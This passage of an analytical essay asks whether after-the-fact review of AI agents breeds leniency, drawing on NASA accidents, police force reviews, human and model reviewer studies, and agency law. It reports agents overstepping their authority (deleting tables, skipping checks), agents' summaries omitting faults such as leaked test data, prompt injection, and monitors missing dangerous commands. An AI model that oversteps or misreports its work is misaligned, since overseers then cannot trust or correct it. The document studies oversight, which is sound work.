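Meiksins (1997), in *Review of The Challenger Launch Decision*, finds Vaughan mostly persuasive but thinks her argument that there was no wrongdoing too often amounts to insisting that people followed the rules. She also had limited access to events at Thiokol. The company's engineers took the extremely unusual step of advising against the launch without hard data, so they may have been more worried beforehand than the record suggests. If so, the damage had become normal only to some of those involved.

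The second shuttle disaster seems to support the theory, but it wasn't an independent test of it. Columbia broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam struck its wing, and NASA had seen foam come loose on at least 30 earlier missions. The accident board compared the two disasters and found few differences in their organisational causes. But Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she joined the board's research staff and wrote a chapter of its report.

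Sedlar and colleagues describe a study by Dillon, Tinsley and others that found the number of reported anomalies fell in the missions before both disasters. The researchers think staff had stopped reporting familiar faults, though the fall could also mean that NASA had repaired some of them. In both cases NASA was also under deadline and budget pressure to launch, so the safe returns can't fully explain its decisions.

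Research on other industries has not established how often normalised deviance ends in catastrophe. Sedlar and colleagues reviewed 33 papers and found that most of the literature was conceptual. Much of it also starts from a disaster and works backwards, and organisations that tolerate a fault for years without an accident are unlikely to be studied. Researchers who already know how events ended are prone to hindsight bias, and Vaughan warns that the signals of danger were much less clear before the accidents than they seemed afterwards.

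### From shuttles to agents

Rehberger, who applied Vaughan's idea to AI in 2025, is most concerned about prompt injection attacks, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the AI will read. Willison had wondered whether anyone would care about the problem without a headline-grabbing case of real economic harm.

Clean records are even less reassuring here than they were for the shuttle. Engineers could inspect the damage to the O-rings, but an agent that would obey a malicious instruction may show no sign of it until it receives one. Attackers also choose when to strike, so three hundred safe runs might only mean that nobody had tried. The rule of three doesn't apply because it assumes a fixed rate of harm.

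Rehberger's argument is still an analogy. Rehberger describes one way companies could become complacent, but a company may also review its agents less because they have improved.

### Telling earned trust from drift

Comparing how fast permission grows with how fast the agent's error rate falls would help separate earned trust from drift. Someone other than the users who grant the permissions should measure the error rate, using a random sample of all the agent's actions and without knowing how they turned out. Overreach has to count as an error even when it did no harm, because otherwise the measurement would judge actions by their results, which is the mistake it is meant to detect.

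Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions of one kind each month. In January, users let 20% of them through unchecked, and an audit finds a 5% error rate, so about 10 errors go unreviewed. By June, users let 60% through. If the error rate has fallen to 1%, about 6 errors go unreviewed, and the wider permission is justified. If it has fallen only to 4%, about 24 go unreviewed, so users have extended the agent's freedom faster than its record supports, even though it has improved.

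The comparison assumes that January's level of checking was about right. Users who began by checking far too much could reasonably accept some rise in unchecked errors. The severity of those errors matters too, since six deleted databases are worse than 24 badly named files.

Small improvements are also hard to measure. An auditor would need to sample about 280 actions in each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 1%, but nearly 7,000 to detect a fall from 5% to 4%. Measuring harm directly would take longer still. If only one error in fifty causes visible harm, an agent with a 5% error rate does visible harm on average once in 1,000 actions, and about 5% of such agents would complete 3,000 actions without any visible harm.

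## What police reviews of force show about judging completed actions

A reviewer has little reason to object when an agent oversteps its authority without causing harm. Police supervisors who review an officer's use of force also judge a finished action, but they often know that it left someone injured or dead. Reviewers in Prince George's County, Maryland, in Seattle and in Chicago have still let more than 99% of cases through, so results are probably not the main influence on their verdicts.

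### How a department reviews force

*Expert Report of Michael E. Graham* (2020) describes how police in Prince George's County review uses of force. Graham, a former assistant sheriff in Los Angeles County, wrote it for police officers who were suing Prince George's County over discrimination. Under the department's policy, an officer who uses force must report it immediately. A supervisor, usually a sergeant, reviews the report, followed by a lieutenant, a captain and the district commander. They are supposed to decide whether the force was within guidelines and whether the officer has the right training. If an officer fires a gun, or someone breaks a bone or goes to hospital, the case also goes to a special team in internal affairs, the unit that investigates misconduct.

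Seattle had a similar chain of review, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Seattle Police Department* (2011). Each reviewer ticked a box on a form to indicate either that the force appeared to be within guidelines or that the incident required further review.

Some places also involve civilians. In Seattle, a civilian ran the internal affairs office but reported to the police chief. An outside auditor and a seven-member civilian board checked the office's work. In Prince George's County, a civilian panel commented on misconduct investigations and recommended findings.

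Both departments also had a system for spotting officers who used force unusually often. In Seattle, seven uses of force or three complaints within six months were supposed to trigger a review of the officer's behaviour. This review was separate from judging whether any one use of force was right.

### *Graham v. Connor*

The constitutional test for police force comes from *Graham v. Connor*, a 1989 US Supreme Court decision. (The plaintiff is not the Graham who wrote the expert report.) According to FindLaw, Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He saw a queue, hurried out and asked the friend to take him elsewhere. Connor, a police officer, saw him rush in and out, became suspicious and followed.

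The Court held that judges must ask how the situation would have looked to a reasonable officer at the scene, without hindsight. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or trying to escape. FLETC, which trains federal law enforcement officers, explains that the officer's own beliefs don't matter. Connor may have honestly thought that Graham was a shoplifter, but judges ask whether a reasonable officer could have thought so.

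This is close to the verdict a reviewer should reach on an agent's action, because it depends on what was known at the time. It should also keep reviewers from using hindsight to call force excessive just because someone died, or justified just because it left no mark.

*Who Is the Reasonable Police Officer?* (Chang, 2022) notes that critics consider the test vague, hard for courts to apply and too deferential to the police. Judging each act separately can also hide a pattern. Prince George's County told its reviewers to rely on the "facts known to the officer at the time", and Graham objects that this left no room to consider whether the officer used force repeatedly or in a discriminatory way. That limit is reasonable for judging one incident, but it makes the reviews a poor basis for deciding how much freedom the officer should have in future.

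### The records

Associated Press (2020) reported that the Prince George's department had found force justified in all but 15 of 6,805 incidents from 2016 to 2019, a figure taken from Graham's report. In *Expert Report*, Manger (2020), a former police chief and the county's own expert, disputes that count. Manger explains that the database creates a separate entry for every pairing of an officer with a member of the public at the scene, so one case with nine officers and four civilians produced 36 entries. Going by the case numbers, Manger puts the true total at about 2,700 reviews.

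The correction barely changes the approval rate. If the 15 adverse findings came from 15 separate cases, they would be about 0.6% of 2,700. The real share could be lower, since the same pairing may have inflated the count of adverse entries too.

Graham also examined reports covering 1,219 uses of force and found no case where a command officer disagreed that the force was reasonable. One lieutenant reviewed 134 of them and one sergeant reviewed 99, and both approved every one.

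Federal investigators obtained about 1,230 Seattle police reports of force from January 2009 to April 2011. Reviewers had referred five of them, or 0.4%, for further review. Police officials told investigators that supervisors sometimes asked for more work informally, but the investigators received no documents showing this.

Policing experts then judged a random sample of the same reports for the federal team and concluded that officers had used unnecessary or excessive force in about 20% of the incidents, and in 57% of those involving batons. If the 20% figure is right, the 1,230 reports included roughly 250 incidents of improper force, and reviewers had questioned at most five. None of the cases the experts considered excessive had gone to internal affairs.

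The U.S. Department of Justice's *Investigation of the Chicago Police Department* (2017) led to similar criticism. According to WHDH's *Report says Chicago police violated civil rights for years*, reviews of 409 police shootings over five years found only two unjustified. The city had paid more than half a billion dollars to settle misconduct claims since 2004, but the police had not conducted disciplinary investigations in half of those cases.

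### Could outcome bias still explain it?

Seattle is the better test of whether reviewers approve force despite bad results. Its officers had to report physical force only if it caused an injury, could reasonably be expected to cause one, or led to a complaint of injury. Many of the files must therefore have described someone who was hurt. In Prince George's County, officers had to report any physical coercion that met resistance, such as handcuffing someone who pulled away. Many of those cases may have involved no injury, so a high approval rate there is less surprising.

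A police supervisor reviewing a use of force may not see an injury to the suspect as a bad result, though. If the suspect is in custody and no officer is hurt, the supervisor may think the encounter went well, and outcome bias would then favour approval. The records can't rule this out. If so, the reviewers' idea of success matters as much as the bias itself, and that idea may come from loyalty to the officers.

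The federal re-review in Seattle helps narrow down the causes. The experts worked mainly from the department's own reports, so they had largely the same facts as the police reviewers and knew the same outcomes. They also applied *Graham v. Connor*, and if they did so correctly, the large gap between the two sets of judgments must have come mostly from how the police reviewers did their work or from what they stood to lose by objecting.

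### Other reasons to approve

Reviewers often relied on the account of the officer they were judging. Seattle's policy required a supervisor to go to the scene only if officers had used a Taser at least three times or someone needed medical attention there. Even then, supervisors didn't always go. They often failed to interview witnesses, and officers described resistance in stock phrases such as "took a fighting stance". In their summaries, some sergeants referred the next reviewer to the officers' statements, so each further level of review added little information.

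The same thing happened in Chicago, with more serious consequences. WILL's *Shots In The Back, Children Tasered* describes three shootings that followed foot chases. In each case, the department accepted the officers' accounts and found the shooting justified. In one, the account did not match the location of the wounds, and video appeared to show the suspect running away.

But one-sided accounts can't be the whole explanation in Seattle, because the federal experts found excessive force in the officers' own written accounts. In one arrest, an officer used a baton to pry open the mouth of a man suspected of hiding crack cocaine in it. The officer's supervisor noticed that the baton was used improperly, but neither the supervisor nor anyone higher up classed this as unreasonable force.

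A lenient legal standard doesn't explain the gap either if both groups of reviewers were following it. Seattle's vague policy may have contributed, since it did not explain how a supervisor should tell whether force was excessive or what to do if in doubt. A supervisor with no clear method could easily defer to the officer.

Loyalty seems to affect reviews too. US attorney Steven Dettelbach said that people who investigated police use of force in Cleveland admitted they sometimes slanted their reports in the officer's favour (WUSF, 2014). The city's mayor disagreed with some of the federal findings, but WUSF doesn't specify which.

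A misconduct inquiry in Prince George's County suggests what officers can face if they are not loyal. Two officers had reported a colleague whom a court later convicted of assaulting a homeless woman. Internal affairs investigated claims that a lieutenant had pressed them to change their testimony and had called them "the rat squad". A major told investigators that she had sent the lieutenant to speak to one of the officers because "things get hairy" when you complain about a colleague. Internal affairs upheld none of the three charges against the lieutenant. The civilian panel recommended upholding two, but Graham found no reply from the chief in the file and concluded that the department had apparently not accepted the advice. The panel was stricter than internal affairs on the same evidence, though one case can't show how outside and internal reviewers usually compare.

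Even a reviewer with no personal loyalty to an officer may prefer to avoid an adverse finding. Seattle's internal affairs office could close a complaint with a "supervisory intervention", which neither upheld the allegation nor did much to correct the officer. Federal investigators found that the office often used this option for serious allegations, including excessive force, to spare officers the "stigma" of a formal finding. Supervisors also had little reason to fear being too lenient, since the investigators knew of no case in which the department had held a first-line supervisor accountable for a poor review of force.

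Workload is a weaker explanation. Seattle's patrol commander had to review about 500 reports a year, or two each working day, while also running the city's patrols. This might explain hurried approvals at that level. But the work at lower levels was spread among many people, and no watch commander referred a report. In Prince George's County, the lieutenant's 134 reviews come to about three a month over four years. Even if the true number was double, the lieutenant would have had time to read the files.

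No one has measured how much each of these explanations contributed. Accountability seems especially important, because it can affect even a reviewer with enough time and information. After criticism from the federal team, Seattle set up a committee to examine force reports, which began routinely sending cases back for more work. The speed of this change suggests that the department's expectations of its reviewers partly explained the earlier approval rate, though the committee may also have sent back cases of lawful force for better paperwork.

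### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Manger responds to the charge of "rubber-stamping" by arguing that a well-trained force should have a high approval rate. If officers know and follow the rules, reviewers will find little to reject. This is a fair point, and the approval rate alone can't refute it.

Suppose force is unjustified in a share *e* of cases, and reviewers wrongly approve a share *m* of those. If they never reject lawful force, the share of cases they reject is

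*e* × (1 − *m*).

Seattle's reviewers questioned 0.4% of reports. That rate would result if 0.4% of the force was unjustified and reviewers caught all of it, or if 20% was unjustified and they missed 98% of it. The approval rate alone therefore can't show whether unjustified force was rare or reviewers missed most of it.

Manger adds that only about 0.6% of the county's stops and arrests led to a review of force. This shows that officers rarely used force, but not how often they were right to use it.

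The same confusion affected the debate in Seattle. Matthew Hickman, a former Justice Department statistician, complained in Crosscut's *City of Seattle should brush aside feds' police lawsuit threat* (2012) that the federal team would not explain how it reached the 20% figure, and set out to replicate it. According to Q13 Fox's *Private study*, Hickman and Loren Atherley then analysed 1,240 incidents and found that Seattle police used force about 2.4 times per 100 arrests. Both figures could be right, although the news report presents them as contradictory. If a fifth of those uses were excessive, there would be about one excessive use for every 200 arrests.

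Hickman's stronger objection is to the criteria. He told KBIA (2012) that definitions of excessive force vary widely, and he suspected that the federal one was too broad. The experts counted force as improper if it was "unnecessary or excessive", and people may reasonably disagree about what was necessary. The experts also knew how each incident had ended and were working on an investigation that followed several widely publicised incidents, so they may have judged the officers more harshly. But they left dozens of suspicious cases uncounted because the reports were too poor for them to classify the force used.

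The US attorney in Seattle, Jenny Durkan, dismissed arguments over whether the true share of incidents involving unjustified force was 20%, 10% or 5%. The difference matters little for judging the reviewers, because even at 5%, five referrals would mean they had missed at least 92% of the unjustified incidents. They could have caught every case only if the federal figure was about fifty times too high.

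In May 2025 the U.S. Department of Justice announced that it was retracting its findings against eight police agencies, including those in Minneapolis, Louisville and Phoenix but not those in Seattle, Cleveland or Chicago. It said the Minneapolis and Louisville lawsuits relied on "flawed methodologies and incomplete data" and wrongly equated statistical disparities with intentional discrimination. The announcement followed a change of administration and included no new review of the incidents, so it is weak evidence about whether the force was lawful. It does show why a re-review needs published criteria that someone else can apply to the same files.

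Neither expert gives an error rate for Prince George's County based on an independent re-review of a random sample. The number they are arguing about is consistent with both Graham's suspicion and Manger's praise.

### Does lenient review lead to more force?

Approving past force might encourage officers to use more of it, and some Seattle records fit this idea. In 2010, 20 of the 461 officers who used force accounted for 18% of the incidents. One officer used force 20 times in 14 months, and in four reviews a supervisor found the officer had acted with good reason. Federal investigators considered some of that force excessive. Another officer reached the threshold for a review in March 2010 but was not reviewed until October, after using force six more times.

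However, an officer who works nights in a violent district will probably use force more often whatever supervisors do. Manger similarly notes that the lieutenant who approved so many reports worked in the district with the most crime. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would need to compare officers whose doubtful uses of force passed review with similar officers whose doubtful uses of force did not. When reviewers question only five reports in 1,230, almost no officers fall into the second group.

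The evidence from changes in oversight is mixed. Prince George's County had an independent police monitor until 2009 under an agreement with the federal government, and Graham cites a study that found a significant rise in force there from 2010 to 2014. Seattle entered a court-supervised reform agreement in 2012. According to The Columbian's *Seattle police killings rose under federal oversight according to data analysis*, the monitor reported a 60% fall in the most serious types of force between 2014 and 2021, but fatal police shootings increased.

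These before-and-after figures can't isolate the effect of review, because reform agreements also change training, weapons policy and reporting rules, and crime rates change for other reasons. Stricter supervision can also raise the recorded amount of force, because officers start to report shoves they once left out. The police evidence therefore supports the claim that reviewers can be very lenient, but it provides little evidence about whether their leniency makes officers bolder.

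### From officers to agents

An engineer who reads only an agent's closing summary is in much the same position as a police commander who reads only the officer's statement, because both depend on the agent or officer to mention anything that might count against them. The engineer can usually check the log as well, but a complete log won't help much if nobody is responsible for acting on it. Seattle's supervisors had damaging facts in front of them and still approved the use of force.

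A police reviewer may have to ride in a patrol car with the officer the next day, and an adverse verdict can end the officer's career. An engineer reviewing an agent's work faces neither pressure, but after rejecting the work may have to redo it, miss a deadline or admit to having given the agent too much access. A paid auditor who didn't set the task would avoid most of these problems, but might face others if their company sells the agent.

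There is also less reason to be lenient with an agent. The Supreme Court tells judges to allow for police officers often having to decide quickly in tense, uncertain situations, but a coding agent that finds an unused database table can leave it alone and ask. Reviewers can adopt the Court's rule against hindsight without giving the agent the benefit of the doubt that an officer gets in a struggle.

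Finally, approving an officer's use of force does not change the law that governs the next arrest, though the officer may feel freer to use force again. By contrast, a user who accepts an agent's action can at the same time give it standing permission for later actions.

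## How well people and models review what AI agents do

People who review AI agents may be less lenient than police supervisors, who are judging colleagues. The largest study of how people review agents covers approval before the agent acts. It measures how carefully people check an agent's proposed actions, but it can't reveal outcome bias because the reviewers don't yet know the result. It is also the main support for the rival view that approval in advance works no better than approval afterward.

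### Approving commands before they run

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users of its coding agent approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act. As with the police records, the approval rate alone doesn't show how many of those approvals were mistakes. Users reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But these rejections don't show that users are good at spotting danger in a plan. They may simply prefer a different approach, which is easy to ask for before the work has started.

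Planting a bad request tests reviewers more directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The company's auto mode, in which a classifier model replaces the human approver, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

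The testers also got worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, in which people scrutinize less after many requests for approval, but the people who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within a session explains little of the overall failure, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even near the start. They may have brought the habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work.

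If reviewers tire badly enough, asking them for fewer approvals could make an agent safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action for a set number of reviews and then becomes less reliable. With that number set at 25, sending the reviewer all 125 actions in the test set let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the 64% of actions that a model had scored as riskiest let 42% of the dangerous ones through. These results follow from the assumptions about fatigue, and Turan says a study of real reviewers is still needed. Anthropic's figures suggest that the simulated reviewer catches far too many dangerous actions before it tires.

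The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, which may have made them careless. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what, and that may have made them more careful than usual. The planted command was clearly dangerous, whereas real overreach is often ambiguous. When Turan had a model label the 125 actions while playing different kinds of reviewer, it labeled 45 of them safe as the "cautious" reviewer and 87 as the "pragmatic" one.

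The classifier does worse on ambiguous cases too. In an earlier test by Anthropic, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. The company drew these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also looked at real use in May and June 2026. It had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, on a scale from 0 to 10, where 7 was comparable to deleting rows from a production database. The model found harm rated 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

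This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose which mode to work in, and those who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged, which Anthropic's post doesn't give. Suppose, for illustration, that they flagged one in 1,000 manual sessions and three in 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have the higher rate instead of the lower one.

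Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer. It published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, and it reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. Willison agrees that constantly asking people to click "OK" won't keep them safe, but points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

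A person who carefully reads every command may well do better than the classifier. The tester study suggests that such people are rare, at least among paid testers, and that prior approval, as most people practise it, offers little protection.

### Checking finished work

Some companies now ask people to judge only the finished work. At the self-driving company Nuro, agents work overnight and engineers receive finished pull requests by morning. These engineers can see whether the tests passed before they consider how the agent did the work, which is the situation the first premise describes.

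Developers seem to rely heavily on test results. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents assumed code was correct if it passed unit tests. Passing tests are fair evidence that the code works, but almost no evidence that the agent was right to take other actions along the way, such as deleting a database table.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how people check AI output in a simpler task. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures to imitate common AI errors. Some participants had to supply the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants did but also rejected fewer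 correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. An engineer who rejects an agent's finished work may face hours of extra work, far more than typing in a number.

The participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for valid figures. Overreach resembles the harder kind, because a reviewer can't recognise it without knowing what the task allowed. People with favourable attitudes to AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no clear difference, although a larger one might have.

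One result counts against the idea that reviewers quickly become complacent. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others, but this did not affect how participants handled the next seven. This is a weak test of growing trust, because participants had to judge the first three figures for themselves, and those who saw three correct ones may not have known they were correct. Three figures are also very few compared with months of working with an agent.

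There is less evidence about how well people review agents' code than about how well models review it. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, altered 100 software projects so that five documented behaviours in each were wrong but every existing test still passed. One such change would make a program that should accept only exact answers also accept answers with a similar meaning. Eight models then looked for the changes. Working from the code and documentation without special help, they scored between 0.13 and 0.69 out of 1 for their explanations of what had changed.

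Sun and colleagues also tested models on 100 real coding sessions in which a user had objected to an agent's action. The models received each session up to the objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. They pointed to relevant evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. The average rate for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third of the logs to 42% in the longest third.

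A person had noticed the problem in every one of those sessions, so people catch some agent mistakes that models miss. The test can't measure how much people overlook, because the researchers included only sessions where someone objected.

### The agent's own summary

A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message can't detect a fault that leaves the message unchanged. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated customer support desk, where an agent is supposed to check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. If the agent skips the check but refunds the right amount, its reply to the customer is the same as if it had checked.

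Mohammadi took correct runs, inserted one fault in a copy of each, and asked a model to judge both versions. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. When the model saw only the customer's request and the final reply, it flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. A person who sees only the reply must also be unable to detect them, however careful they are.

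When Mohammadi showed the model the full log and told it to check each step, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 correct runs. When the model saw the full log but had to judge only the reply, its flag rates for faulty and correct runs differed by 69 percentage points instead of 100. An engineer who opens a log to see whether the test passed may similarly overlook the deletion.

The model that checked each step also missed certain errors. In some runs, Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to the reply. The model flagged one of the four every time it appeared, but caught any of the other three in only one of 42 runs. A smaller model was useless as a reviewer because it flagged every correct run as faulty.

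These were artificial faults, but summaries can leave out important facts in real work too. Sun and colleagues gave OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, five research tasks adapted from real problems. In one task, a model's score appeared to improve because data meant for checking it had leaked into its training. In another, the checks on a connection to an outside service passed only because they reused a stored response. Codex didn't disclose these problems until the researchers added a procedure that made it review its work against the evidence. The study covers only five cases, which the researchers chose, so it can't show how often this happens.

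Even a reviewer with the full log may give too much weight to the agent's account. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) warns that model judges can pass a failed run because the agent explained its plan well and ended with a polished confirmation. For a similar reason, Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its classifier, which receives only what the user wrote and what the agent did. The classifier did worse in testing when the company added the agent's messages and the output of its tools.

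### Do good results make these reviewers lenient?

This evidence shows that reviewers miss a lot, but it doesn't show that good results make them miss more. No published experiment seems to have asked people to judge the same decision by an AI agent when only the result differed. So the first premise is untested for agents, and the case for it rests mainly on studies of people judging other people.

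In the nearest experiment with human evaluators, Hobson, Yesberg and colleagues (2021, *Artificial fairness?*) asked 642 UK residents to read about a police decision, either to stop and search someone or to send more officers to a crime hotspot. The officer relied on personal experience in some versions and on an algorithm in others, and the decision then succeeded or failed. Success raised trust in the decision by a little over half a standard deviation, and the effect was about the same whether the officer had relied on experience or the algorithm. Participants also rated successful decisions as less biased.

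People who read about the algorithm succeeding were also more supportive of police algorithms in general than people who read about it failing. Success made no such difference among those who read about an officer's own judgment, although the evidence for this contrast was borderline (*p* = 0.053). This lends some support to the idea that one good result makes people more willing to give a machine a wider role.

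It still isn't clear that anyone was biased. The participants didn't know how reliable the algorithm was, so they could reasonably treat a success as evidence that it worked. As in the original bypass study, every group knew the result.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about an AI that caused financial losses by choosing harmful means to reach a harmless goal. They judged the AI more severely than its user and thought it was better able to foresee the result. But every participant read about a loss, so the study can't show how they would have judged the same choice if it had done no harm.

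### Outcome bias in model judges

Language models increasingly do the reviewing, and they may have their own biases. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) cites a replication in which models judging legal responsibility showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. Nakayashiki's own experiment comes closest to testing the first premise in models, because it holds the decision fixed and assigns the result.

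In each of 256 invented tasks, an agent had used one of two tools. Records of at least 180 runs per tool showed that one tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the other 50% to 70%. The researcher decided whether the agent's run succeeded or failed. A model then wrote a lesson from that run, and a fresh copy of the same model read the lesson and the records before choosing a tool for the next run.

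After the better tool failed by chance, models that read the lesson chose the worse tool in 11.6% of the next runs, compared with 0.4% for models that read an irrelevant note. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the lesson's estimated effect was only 0.2 percentage points. The lessons thus made models overreact to bad luck but had almost no effect after good luck. The argument about agents depends on the opposite pattern.

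The experiment measured which tool a model would use next, though, not whether it judged the earlier choice to be right. Avoiding a tool that has just failed can also be sensible if it might still be broken. The effect was only 4.2 points when the records included a statement that failures were independent, and 18.1 points when they didn't. The prompts may also have contributed to the imbalance, because models received a different one after a failure, which asked for recovery procedures.

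Mohammadi's support desk includes another partial test. In 50 runs, the agent refunded the full price without checking eligibility. This was the right amount in 25 of them, but in the other 25 the shop should have deducted a restocking fee. The model that checked each step flagged the missing check in all 50, even when the refund was correct. But a model that flags every fault can't show a difference between the two groups. The test is also limited because the agent had read the refund policy, so overpaying wasn't simply bad luck.

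Irrelevant information can change a model's verdict even after the model has checked the facts. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), two judges examined the same database migration, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had moved. One had received a false warning that appeared to come from an expert, and it scored the run 0.70 instead of 0.99. A message that all tests had passed might raise a score in the same way, but this example doesn't test that.

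### The experiment that would settle it

A study of how people review agents' actions could follow the design of the online replication by Aiyer and colleagues. Software engineers would read the log of an agent that fixes a failing test and deletes a table without checking whether anything uses it. All of them would learn that, say, 5% of such tables are in use, so that they learn nothing new about the risk from the result. One group would then read that nothing broke, another that a billing job failed, and a third that the result is not yet known.

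Each engineer would answer separately whether the deletion was right, whether to restore the table, and whether the agent may delete the next one without asking. If the first premise is right, engineers who know nothing broke will rate the deletion more highly than those who don't know the result. If those two groups agree and only the engineers who know the billing job failed rate it lower, the bias makes reviewers harsher and the premise is wrong. All three groups might also judge the deletion the same way, but those who know nothing broke might be more willing to let the agent delete the next table without asking. The first premise would then have to be replaced with one about trust instead of judgment.

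Since harm is rare, even a small bias towards approval would matter. Detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups with 80% power takes about 390 people per group, so a study with three groups would need nearly 1,200. Half of each group could start with only the agent's summary and a link to the log. Researchers could then see whether people who know that nothing broke are less likely to open the log.

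A version for model judges would only require changing one line at the end of the log. It would also be cheap. Nakayashiki collected about 90,000 answers from 11 models for $543.

### Before or after?

Later review has advantages of its own, though the weakness of prior approval doesn't by itself make it better. The reviewer can see the whole task, run the code and ask why each change was necessary, and is interrupted once instead of a hundred times. An engineer with half an hour to supervise 100 actions has 18 seconds for each if they arrive one at a time. If the engineer reviews them all at the end, they can skip the routine edits and spend ten minutes on a deletion.

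A simple comparison shows when this is worth the risk. Suppose prior approval prevents a share *b* of harm. Later review catches a share *a*, and people can reverse a share *r* of what it catches. Later review then does more good if

*a* × *r* > *b*.

If *b* is the testers' 13.6% and later review catches 60% of the harm, later review does better than prior screening when people can reverse more than about 23% of what they catch. But if prior screening stops 89%, as the classifier did in Anthropic's test, later review can't match it unless it catches nearly all the harm and nearly all of that is reversible. When harm can't be undone, *r* is zero, so even a careless check beforehand is better than a thorough one afterwards.

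Anthropic's auto mode roughly follows this logic. The agent can edit project files without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions and lets the user review the changes later. A classifier screens commands before they run if they could do more damage. Whether review happens before or after an action therefore depends on the action rather than on how much the user trusts the agent.

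Reversing harm also requires someone to notice it in time. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues observe in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that errors surface quickly in software, where programs can check the output, but that legal work needs a qualified person to assess it. An agent's mistake in a contract might stay hidden until a dispute years later. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that reviewing outputs can't reliably catch agents' errors, so people need to oversee agents while they run, even though it is hard to keep up.

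## What agency law requires before a past act can be ratified

The third premise is that approving one action tends to widen what the agent may do next. Courts have long faced a similar question about employees, brokers and lawyers, who sometimes exceed their instructions and whose employers or clients sometimes keep the results. The rules courts developed mostly separate accepting a past act from permitting future ones.

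### Two kinds of authority

Agency law covers relationships in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. A broker who sells a house for its owner is an agent, and so is a bank teller. In the United States, the standard reference is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), which summarises the rules courts have developed. Judges often follow it, although it isn't a statute.

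An agent has actual authority for an act if, at the time, they reasonably believe from the principal's words or conduct that the principal wants them to do it. Instructions rarely cover everything, so some of this authority is implied. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of a boss who tells an assistant at 3 p.m. to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m., then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays $150 for the most expensive of three delivery services. The assistant probably had authority to pay that price, even though the boss never approved it.

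Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that an agent has authority because of something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop owner privately tells a manager to stop ordering stock but still sends the manager to meet suppliers. The manager no longer has actual authority to place orders, but a supplier who doesn't know about the instruction could probably hold the owner to an order the manager placed.

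An agent with neither actual nor apparent authority generally can't commit the principal to a contract, but the principal can choose to ratify it afterward.

### How ratification works

Ratification makes an unauthorised past act count as authorised. It begins with affirmance, in which the principal shows that they accept the act. In an example from Kleinberger's *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (2011), Sally hires Ralph to buy her a used car and tells him not to buy a foreign one. Ralph buys a BMW at a great price. Sally ratifies the purchase by saying she'll take the car because the deal is so good.

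Silence can also amount to affirmance. Kleinberger describes a janitor who, without authority, offers a man a job as resident manager of an apartment building. The landlord hears about the offer and that the man is about to quit his current job to take it, but says nothing. Because anyone would expect an objection in that situation, the landlord's silence ratifies the offer. Legal systems differ on when silence counts as ratification. In *Ocean Acc. & Guarantee Corp., Ltd., v. Denner*, an Oklahoma case from 1952, long silence could raise a presumption of ratification if the principal knew or should have known of the act. According to DeMott's *Ratification*, South African courts find ratification only if there is no other reasonable interpretation of the principal's conduct.

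A principal can also ratify an act by keeping its benefit, but only if they know where the benefit came from. Suppose the janitor offers a tenant a year's lease with $50 a month off the rent in return for mowing the grass. If the landlord knows about the offer and lets the tenant mow, the tenant can enforce the whole bargain, but if the landlord doesn't know, the tenant can claim only the value of the mowing. The Louisiana Civil Code's *Ratification* (1984) also requires this knowledge.

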